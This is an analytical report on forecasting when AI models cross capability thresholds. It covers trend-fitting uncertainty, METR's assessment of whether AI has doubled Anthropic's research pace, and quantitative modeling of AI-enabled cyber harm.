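Suppose that a capability index stands at 150 and grows by 15 points a year, and that the threshold is 165. The central forecast is a crossing in 12 months. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 2 points for the current level and 4 points a year for the growth rate, and that new models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that a frontier model released t years from now is past the threshold is

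P = Φ((150 + 15t − 165) / s), where s² = 2² + (4t)² + 3²

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. After six months, the expected index is 157.5 and s is √(4 + 4 + 9), or 4.1. The threshold is 1.8 standard deviations above the expected index, so the probability of crossing it is 3%. That probability rises to 50% at 12 months and 86% at 18 months.

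Suppose the threshold's position is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5 points. This adds 25 to s² and raises the six-month probability to 12%.

Finally, suppose there is a 30% chance that growth has already doubled to 30 points a year. With doubled growth, the expected index after six months is exactly 165, so the probability of having crossed the threshold is 50%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 24%. The next section covers how to judge from data whether growth has doubled.

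| Uncertainty included | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, growth rate and scatter | 3% | 50% | 86% |
| Also the threshold's position | 12% | 50% | 81% |
| Also a 30% chance of doubled growth | 24% | 64% | 87% |

The probability of crossing the threshold within six months rises about sevenfold, while the time until the probability reaches 50% falls only from 12 months to just under 10. A forecaster could therefore correctly expect the crossing in about ten months and still give it a nearly one-in-four chance of happening within six.

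Extra uncertainty about the level, the growth rate or the threshold makes a crossing more likely while the expected index is below the threshold and less likely once it is above, which is why 86% falls to 81%. A forecaster who gives a very low near-term probability therefore needs to know the growth rate and the threshold quite precisely, and few can show that they do. A later section discusses whether anyone should act at 3%, 12% or 24%.

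Exaggerating the uncertainty can also produce an unjustified warning. With steady growth, raising the threshold's standard deviation from 5 points to 10 raises the six-month probability to 24%. But it also implies a 7% chance that today's best model is already past the threshold. Testers can often check this, and if they can rule it out, the forecaster should narrow the range.

If growth is steady, uncertainty about the threshold accounts for 25 of the 42 units of variance at six months, and uncertainty about the growth rate for only 4. By 18 months, the growth rate accounts for 36 of 74. So for a deadline a few months away, it is probably more useful to study what score a dangerous model would get than to improve the trend line.

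The formula for P(C) in the first section discounts the crossing probability because a model may pass the threshold score without having the ability. If an analyst has spread the threshold over a range of scores for the same reason, applying the full discount would count part of that uncertainty twice.

### Bootstrapping and its blind spots

The forecaster has to estimate the standard deviations, often by bootstrapping. The forecaster draws a new sample from the list of models at random, with replacement, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. They fit the trend to this sample, record when it crosses the threshold, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of fitted trends that cross by a given date is the estimated probability of crossing by then. Pimpale and colleagues used 10,000 samples for their date forecasts.

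METR bootstraps in layers to get its interval for each model. It first draws families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. If it drew tasks individually, it would treat several versions of the same problem as separate evidence, and the interval would be too narrow.

Pimpale and colleagues found that their date distributions had a longer tail on the late side than on the early side, probably mainly because the time to a crossing is the distance to the threshold divided by the growth rate. In the worked example, growth one standard deviation faster than expected (19 points a year) brings the crossing forward by 2.5 months, while growth one standard deviation slower (11 points a year) delays it by 4.4 months. The longer late tail is not evidence about whether progress is likely to slow down.

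A bootstrap only resamples models already in the data, so if all of them came before a change of pace, the samples won't include any models from after it. Pimpale and colleagues' intervals were based almost entirely on models from before the reasoning era, which may be why the interval for Cybench began too late.

Small samples also cause problems for bootstrapping. Resampling six frontier models with replacement can produce only 462 different samples, however many times it is repeated, and about a third of the resamples leave out the newest model.

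Another mistake is to bootstrap the trend line but ignore the scatter of new models around it, which also affects where the next model might land. In the worked example, leaving out the scatter cuts the six-month probability from 3% to 0.4%. Adding a random deviation to each fitted line before checking whether it has crossed the threshold corrects this.

### Related models and record-setters

The simplest bootstrap also wrongly treats models as independent. Developers often build a model with the same data and methods as its predecessor, and sometimes from the same base model, so a model above the trend is likely to be followed by another above it. If the correlation between neighbouring models is 0.5, twelve models contain about as much information about the trend as four independent ones. The standard error of the growth rate is then about 1.7 times the standard error from an ordinary fit.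 In the worked example, it would rise from 4 to about 7 points a year, and the six-month probability would rise from 3% to 7%. Resampling blocks of neighbouring models, or all of a developer's models together, accounts for some of this correlation.

Errors in the level and the growth rate are also correlated if both come from the same fitted line, because a line that is too steep is usually too high at its end. For evenly spaced models, the correlation is about 0.87. Including it in the original example raises the six-month probability from 3% to 6%.

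When several models come out at about the same time, dependence instead lowers the probability that at least one passes the threshold. Suppose three developers each release a model at month 12, and each model has a 50% chance of passing. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one passes would be 88%. But all three chances depend on the same uncertain trend, so if one model falls short, the others are more likely to as well. Accounting for this reduces the probability to 69%.

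That calculation applies only if the trend describes a typical leading model. If the forecaster fitted the trend to record-setting models, it already describes the best of several models, and counting three chances to cross the threshold would exaggerate the risk.

Record scores tend to be too high, because a model can set a record through luck as well as ability. If three equally good models each have a measurement error of 2 points, the highest of their scores will be 1.7 points too high on average, and with ten models it will be 3.1 points too high. A constant bias moves the crossing date but does not change the growth rate. If the number of models tested rises from three to ten over two years, though, the bias grows and adds about 0.7 points a year to the apparent growth rate.

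Testers may add to the selection effect by choosing which models to test. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR adds only models that it thinks are likely to push the frontier. This is reasonable given the cost of each test, but it leaves few disappointing models on the chart, so the scatter around the trend looks smaller than it is. When scores exist for all the leading models, it is better to fit a trend to all of them, with their errors, and then calculate where the best one should be.

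### When several trends fit equally well

All these calculations assume that the trend has a known form, such as a straight line. Jonas Moss tested that assumption in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data. He fitted four forms to the results of models up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). In the linear form, ability rises by the same amount each year, so the time horizon grows exponentially. In the quadratic form, the time horizon grows superexponentially, so its doubling time keeps shrinking. A power law can curve upward or downward, and the saturating form levels off.

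All four fitted about equally well. Each had a Brier score of 0.067. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. They also scored almost the same on a measure of how well they predicted held-out data. But their forecasts differed greatly, as the table shows for the date when a model reaches a 50% time horizon of one month or of 125 years.

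| Form of trend | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The saturating form almost never reaches either threshold. The other three forms give dates for the one-month threshold that are within ten months of each other, but their dates for the 125-year threshold span more than two and a half years, so the choice of form matters more as the threshold gets further away. Moss also warns that every interval is too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

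Moss still found little difference in fit between the forms after adding older models. Moss added them after someone, apparently on METR's staff, guessed in a reply that data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would favour the linear form or a power law that bends slightly upward. The longer series had a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that the evidence favours hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The argument rests partly on AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. But it applies to a time horizon measured relative to human reliability, and the same piece accepts that METR's own horizons, measured at a fixed success rate, are probably growing exponentially. When Moss tried a form that reaches infinity at a finite date, the data barely changed the estimate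 of that date implied by the initial assumptions.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) raises a similar concern about a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. METR thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually become superexponential, but the model's forecasts are highly sensitive to how superexponential that growth is, and there is little data on this.

When the data can't settle which form the trend takes, the forecaster can assign each form a weight, calculate the crossing probability under each, and take the weighted average. A rough reading of Moss's intervals puts the chance of a one-month time horizon by the end of 2027 at under 1% for the linear form, about 50% for the power law, about 65% for the quadratic and close to zero for the saturating form. Equal weights give an average of about 29%. Weights of 50% for the linear form, 20% each for the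 power law and the quadratic, and 10% for the saturating form give 23%.

It is important to average the probabilities rather than the dates. The three central dates in the table average to early 2028, and a narrow interval around that average would hide both the disagreement among them and the real possibility of a crossing in 2027.

The weights are largely a matter of judgment, because the data do little to distinguish between four forms that fit equally well. A forecaster can make the weights less arbitrary by backtesting each form over the same lead time as the warning, and by asking what would cause growth to speed up or level off. Publishing the weights and the probability under each form also lets readers substitute their own weights. Someone who is certain that growth is exponential will find almost no risk of a one-month horizon by the end of 2027, but this comes from the assumption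 rather than from METR's results.

### Adding human forecasts

Human forecasters can account for things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method or a developer's plans. The two approaches can be compared directly for the end of 2025, because 421 people forecast the same three benchmarks in an AI Digest survey that Epoch AI later analysed. Most of the respondents with AI experience were fairly junior, and as a group they expected fast progress.

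| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Median respondent | Average of the two | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 64% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 1.13 |

Averaging the curve's forecasts with the people's hardly helped on SWE-bench Verified or Cybench, because both missed in the same direction by similar amounts. On RE-Bench, the average was more accurate than the curve but less accurate than the people. Three benchmarks are too few to say which method is generally better, but they show that averaging reduces error only to the extent that the errors differ.

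Forecasters can make the same error for different reasons. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and suggests that they underestimated Cybench partly because they did not extrapolate its trend. Many also expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. A fitted curve can correct the failure to extrapolate. But if respondents had already considered the trend, averaging their forecasts with the curve would count it twice.

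Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest comparing several independent trends, such as compute and time horizons, and being more confident when they agree. This works only if the trends are independent, because two indices based on the same few leaderboards will agree even when both are wrong.

Two common ways to combine probabilities are to average them directly, or to average their log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. If a trend gives a 12% chance of crossing the threshold and a panel of experts gives 30%, the first method gives 21% and the second gives 19%. The methods differ more when one of the probabilities is close to zero, because a very small probability lowers the average of the log-odds much more than it lowers the simple average.

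Forecasters can then adjust the result using their record on past questions. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = A + B × ln(p / (1 − p))

to questions that have already resolved, where p is the original forecast and p′ the corrected one. If past forecasts were too timid, B comes out above 1 and moves new ones away from 50%. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses mostly concerned with AI forecasting programs, reports that this correction improved the programs' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. It also found that 86% of the winners of an autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts, and that winners who capped their most extreme probabilities tended to do better.

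A cap makes sense for warnings too, since hardly any trend is understood well enough to justify a probability of 0.1%. Platt scaling is harder to apply because it needs dozens of resolved questions, and very few dangerous capabilities have had even one. A forecaster could instead estimate its parameters, A and B, from ordinary benchmark questions. Judging by Cybench, however, forecasts about hacking may have larger errors than other forecasts and underestimate progress, which would make warnings late.

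## Detecting a change in the pace of progress

In the previous section's worked example, a 30% chance that growth had already doubled raised the six-month crossing probability from 12% to 24%. A forecaster needs a way to estimate that chance from data. The pace also matters because some capability thresholds concern the speed of progress instead of a score. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers a doubling of the company's pace of progress, and in November 2026 an outside evaluator publicly questioned whether the company had already crossed it.

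### How to test for a break in trend

The simplest test compares a straight line with a line that bends once. If y is a capability index and t is time, the bent line is

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

where τ is the breakpoint, the date of the bend. The index grows at rate b before τ and at rate b + c afterwards. The slope ratio, which is the recent growth rate divided by the earlier one, is therefore (b + c)/b. A ratio of 2 means that one year now brings as much progress as two years did before. If the forecaster fixed τ in advance, the usual test is whether c is more than about twice its standard error.

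Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the index has been rising by 15 points a year and that new models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose also that a new frontier model appears every two months and that the index's rate of increase doubles today. The first new model should land 2.5 points above the old line, which is less than one standard deviation. After four months c should be about 1.9 standard errors above zero, and after six months about 3.1. A doubling should show up within about half a year if the forecaster knows the old line exactly.

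Measuring the ratio precisely takes much longer. At the same rate of releases, it would take about two years to tell a ratio of 2.0 from one of 1.9. The slope of the old line is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 2 points a year if the forecaster estimated it from eight models spread over 19 months. A measured ratio of 2.0 could then reflect a true ratio anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.7. More new models wouldn't narrow that range, because they don't reduce the uncertainty in the old slope.

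By the same numbers, if the next two models score exactly what doubled growth predicts, the chance that growth has doubled rises from 30% to 71%, and a third such model raises it to 98%. This calculation assumes that the old trend line is exact and that growth is either steady or doubled. It will overstate the chance of doubled growth if a single jump could also explain the scores.

Choosing τ after looking at the data makes a break too easy to find. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate were run at ten candidate dates, and the ten tests were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%. Noticing a bend in a chart and testing for a break there has much the same effect, and is more common than deliberately running ten tests.

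One remedy is to charge the bent line for its extra flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of parameters. The curve with the lower BIC wins. A bend adds two parameters, c and τ, so with 16 models it has to reduce the squared errors by at least 29% to be worth including. A better remedy, when there is time for it, is to write down the suspected break and judge it only on models that come out later.

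### Epoch AI's study of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) judged curves by how well they predicted later data. It used four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML's machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a line that could bend once if the bend improved the BIC. A third used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The remaining five were smooth curves that steepen over time, ranging from a very gentle acceleration to a hyperbola.

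The researchers backtested each curve with an expanding window, adding one observation at a time. They could have scored the predictions on the next release alone, or on all releases within 3, 6, 9 or 12 months. They chose in advance to use six months as the main test, so they could not pick whichever period made the results look most striking.

They also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records to daily values, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. For one of these, they drew a line between successive records. Their broad conclusions held in all four versions. They also removed observations to see whether a different curve would then fit best.

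Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of the four measures. The pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. But on any single measure, several of the steepening curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

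WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. This may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in recent training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real acceleration.

The winning curve relies partly on hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to draw the second line. Sorting models by type is still less arbitrary than picking a date by eye. Epoch AI also points out that several things changed within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so "reasoning" may not be the right name for the cause.

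The three measures that accelerated are also less varied than they appear, because they all rely on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The study therefore better supports assuming a faster pace for hacking, where a program can often confirm success, than for abilities that a person must judge.

### Anthropic's threshold and the first signs of a break

Anthropic's policy sets its early-warning threshold for AI research at two years of progress in one year, if automation is a plausible cause. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes this as a twofold "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Applying the threshold requires a measure of progress, a baseline period and a judgment about the cause. It also requires checking the policy version, because Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for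 automated AI research among the policy changes since its previous report.

"Two years in one" can refer to the current pace or to the total progress over a completed year, and the two measures can reach that threshold on quite different dates. Suppose the pace rises steadily to double its old level over twelve months and then stays there. On the day it reaches double, the company has made only a year and a half of progress in the past year. The total for the past year doesn't reach two until a year later, which is a long delay for an early warning.

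Anthropic's February 2026 risk report focused on whether a model could fully automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and objected that research could speed up substantially before full automation, which would also increase the danger. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic's staff survey was small and coarse, and its summary of the results counted one missing answer as a "no".

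By then the company's own index, the AECI, had departed from its trend. It had risen by about 13.6 points a year across eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend line, a level expected roughly five months later at the old pace. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the normal error.

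Anthropic noted that Opus 4.7 did not directly affect the slope ratio, because Mythos Preview had already scored higher and the calculation uses only models that advance the frontier. This is a reasonable way to track the best available model, but it makes the test for a change in pace one-sided, because a surprisingly strong model raises the ratio and a later model on the old trend does not lower it. Mythos also reportedly belonged to a new class of larger models, so some of its lead may have been a one-time jump due to its size.

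### What the August report said in public and in private

Anthropic published its next risk report, covering February to July, on 14 August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Its argument therefore relied more on the pace of progress.

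Anthropic reported in the public version that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the main finding was that AI had significantly sped up research but had not yet doubled its pace.

METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

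METR was right about this. An estimate of 1.97 with a standard error of 0.2 would mean a 44% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not to zero. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered most to anyone asking whether the company might have crossed a threshold at 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

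### METR's estimates of the slope ratio

On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research and a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. For the assessment, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

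The table sets METR's main estimate, which covers growth in the AECI since October 2025, beside others.

| Basis of the estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model | about 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

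Zvi reports the Haiku figure and adds that, about six weeks before METR's assessment, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document its developer published with the model) had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range from 1.1 to 2.9 and the estimate of 1.4. METR based its overall judgment on interviews and internal data as well as benchmarks, and Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

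The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of models, break date or scale, and the scale can change the answer a good deal. An index like the AECI infers the size of its units from the tasks, so different assumptions about how hard those tasks are will stretch or shrink parts of the scale.

Suppose the index rose from 120 to 135 in the year before a break and from 135 to 164 in the year after, for a ratio of 1.9. If each point above 150 represents only three-quarters as much ability as a point below it, the second year's gain falls from 29 points to 25.5 and the ratio falls to 1.7. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer 1.9 to many other values between 1.1 and 2.9.

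A single jump could explain the public results, but it would become easier to distinguish from a faster pace over time. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with other trend lines and read the recent pace as about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year. If the pace changed in October 2025, models should have been about 7 points above the old trend line by April 2026 and about 14 points above it by October 2026. A single jump of 5.8 points would look much the same in April, but by October it would leave models about 8 points below where the faster pace would put them.

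The unreleased models therefore provided an important test, on fresh data, of the break that Mythos had suggested. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October. They are evidence against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with faster growth. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well.

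Some of the new points may also add less information than they appear to. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them. dprkay infers that they share base models with those public models. If so, they are closer to repeat measurements than to independent evidence about the trend.

### Why including other developers lowers the ratio

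The baseline probably explains much of the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. After METR's report, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's frontier had already sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Nearly all of that speedup came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. Anthropic's own trend sped up in late 2025, also about twofold, and the change is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal data.

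A baseline that includes OpenAI's models already contains the 2024 speed-up, so a later speed-up looks smaller by comparison. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow early period as one reason it might be overstating the acceleration.

nostalgebraist goes further and asks whether Anthropic's bend is simply the effect of training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to AI agents doing research, because agents were not good enough then. If one company's pace could double without their help, another's could too.

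METR accepts part of this, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. If the cause was a late switch to a better training method, the trend should bend once and then grow steadily. If the cause was each model helping to build the next, the growth rate should keep rising. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after the bend, though the data are sparse and noisy. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, but outsiders can't examine most of that evidence.

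The choice of baseline matters less for estimating when a dangerous capability will arrive, because that estimate depends on the current pace in points per year. A slow 2024 raises the slope ratio without bringing the next threshold any closer. If a rule is written as a ratio, though, the choice of baseline can determine whether a company has exceeded the rule's limit.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

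METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This figure is subjective, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

The two estimates show that "progress has doubled" and "AI has doubled our speed" are different claims. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.9 − 0.72, or 1.18 times the old one. AI makes progress 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. For AI to double the speed while still accounting for 80% of the increase, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one.

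According to Benzinga's summary, Anthropic's public statement in August compared research with AI to research without it. On METR's figures for October, such a statement could be true even while total progress was close to double. But the threshold in Anthropic's policy depends on whether total progress has doubled, and automation need only be a plausible cause.

Surveys of staff are a poor substitute for either number. In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic employees reported, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express describes this as double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Someone who can write an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for it to run, and the result may be useless.

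Redwood Research's best guess was that if AI made employees' work go four times as fast, AI progress would speed up by a factor of only 1.75. It thought a fourfold speed-up of work was very unlikely at the time, and estimated the actual figure at about 1.55.

The interviews add some detail about the mechanism. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff described AI mostly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon play a larger role. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

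### A threshold inside the interval

Treating METR's 95% interval as a probability distribution with a median of 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above the threshold of 2. The threshold would therefore count as crossed if the developer must be able to rule out a crossing, but not if a crossing must be more likely than not.

If the uncertainty stays proportionally as wide, the top of the interval reaches 2 when the central estimate is about 1.4, and the bottom reaches 2 when it is about 2.5. A threshold of 2 could therefore mean any central estimate in that range, unless the policy states how sure the company must be. The policy should also fix the scale, the baseline period and the models to include before the results arrive, since each can change the ratio by more than the difference between 1.9 and 2.

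The verdicts therefore differed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi, went further after reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, writing that it looked as if the company had already crossed the threshold.

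Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling the disagreement. Outsiders can check whether the public models' scores bend upwards, but they can't recalculate the AECI from its internal benchmarks or see the analysis of bottlenecks and much of the evidence behind the 80%. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material. It also acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a more serious problem because another analyst might have read the same data differently.

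Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". In the full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

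That is a drawback of openness, but it applies much more to training methods than to index scores, break dates and confidence intervals, which reveal little about how to build a model. McCandlish also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its policy.

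## Estimating real-world harm from benchmark scores

A hospital deciding whether to replace its old software needs rough estimates of how likely an attack is and how much it would cost. A forecast that AI models will soon score 90% on a hacking benchmark provides neither. Estimating harm from the score is the last of the four inferences behind a warning, and usually the one with the least data. Some analysts build a model of how the harm would come about and estimate each part. Others ask people how likely the harm would be if an AI model reached a given score.

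### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a version of the first approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025). The paper criticises developers' safety frameworks for setting capability thresholds without measuring the risk itself. Its method is meant to let analysts claim, for example, that if a model scores above some value, expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion with 90% confidence. A regulator could compare that estimate with a limit, as in aviation, where the US regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

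The method starts with scenarios. Analysts combine a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack, then keep the combinations that matter most. Next they break each scenario into four factors, whose product is the expected harm per year:

H = N × A × P × D

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success. The third step is to estimate these factors for a baseline world in which attackers get no real help from AI. Analysts then choose "key risk indicators", such as benchmarks, and ask experts what each factor would be if a model reached various scores. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to produce a range of possible harm.

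Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups make 10 attempts each a year, that 2% of attempts succeed and that each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Now suppose a new model raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts per group to 15, the success rate to 4% and the damage per success to $1.2 million. The expected harm rises to about $43 million a year, more than four times the baseline, even though no single factor more than doubled.

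Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 4. But one mistaken belief, perhaps about how readily criminals adopt new tools, could make all four estimates wrong by a factor of 2 in the same direction, and the product would then be wrong by a factor of 16.

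### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measures all harm in dollars.

They divided each attack into stages and assumed that it fails if any stage fails. Small improvements across the stages therefore multiply, as they do on benchmarks that give credit only when every part of an answer is right. Raising the chance of success at each of five stages from 60% to 70% more than doubles the overall chance, from 8% to 17%. But a single stage where AI doesn't help can keep the overall chance low, however good models become at the others.

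The baseline figures come mostly from incident data covering the previous two or three years. Murray and colleagues argue that AI gave attackers little help in that period, since GPT-4o could solve only 12.5% of Cybench's hacking challenges in May 2024. But the baseline may include that small amount of help, which would make the estimated uplift slightly too small.

They considered about two dozen benchmarks as indicators and rejected most of them, often because the questions were multiple-choice or a language model graded the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, the latter a set of 40 real security flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and measured a model's ability by the hardest task it could solve.

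Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people, though several of the scenarios depend on deception. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for this, so they assumed that a model's hacking score gives some indication of its other abilities. But a model might be good at finding security flaws and still write unconvincing messages. If instead it wrote convincing messages but hacked poorly, the harm would come before the benchmark scores gave any warning.

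Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one of the scenarios using a modified Delphi process, in which participants give estimates separately, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 100%. They also disagreed more about the effect of AI when the benchmark task was harder. This is a problem for forecasters, because warnings are about scores that no model has reached yet, for which experts' estimates of harm vary most.

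Running the same process for all nine scenarios would have taken a lot of experts' time, so Murray and colleagues also had language models act as experts. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values. The models' probability estimates were similar to those of the human experts, but their quantity estimates were often much lower. The models' estimates also expressed less uncertainty, especially about highly capable AI. If the human experts were right, the scenarios that relied on language models understate both the harm and the uncertainty.

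In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of the time increased expected harm above the baseline. It rose significantly further if a model could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. All four factors contributed to the increase. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right given the spread of the experts' estimates. The risk models are more useful for finding out which estimates matter most and where experts disagree.

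The mapping also became outdated quickly. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks that were not saturated so that their risk models would cover abilities beyond those of current AI. When they wrote, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 60% on Cybench. About two months after they published, an AI model passed 90%. On Cybench, the estimates for a fully capable model now roughly applied to an existing one, and no higher score could indicate further risk.

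An advantage of these estimates is that researchers can test them against actual losses. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and annual losses barely change, they should revise the model. This check works better for fraud and ransomware, which happen constantly, than for biological attacks, where years without an attack only put a rough upper limit on the risk. Even for cybercrime, the check is slow, and better defences could hide an increase in attackers' abilities.

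### Asking for the risk if a score is reached

A conditional forecast takes much less work than a risk model. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). It asked them for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI had particular abilities in early 2026.

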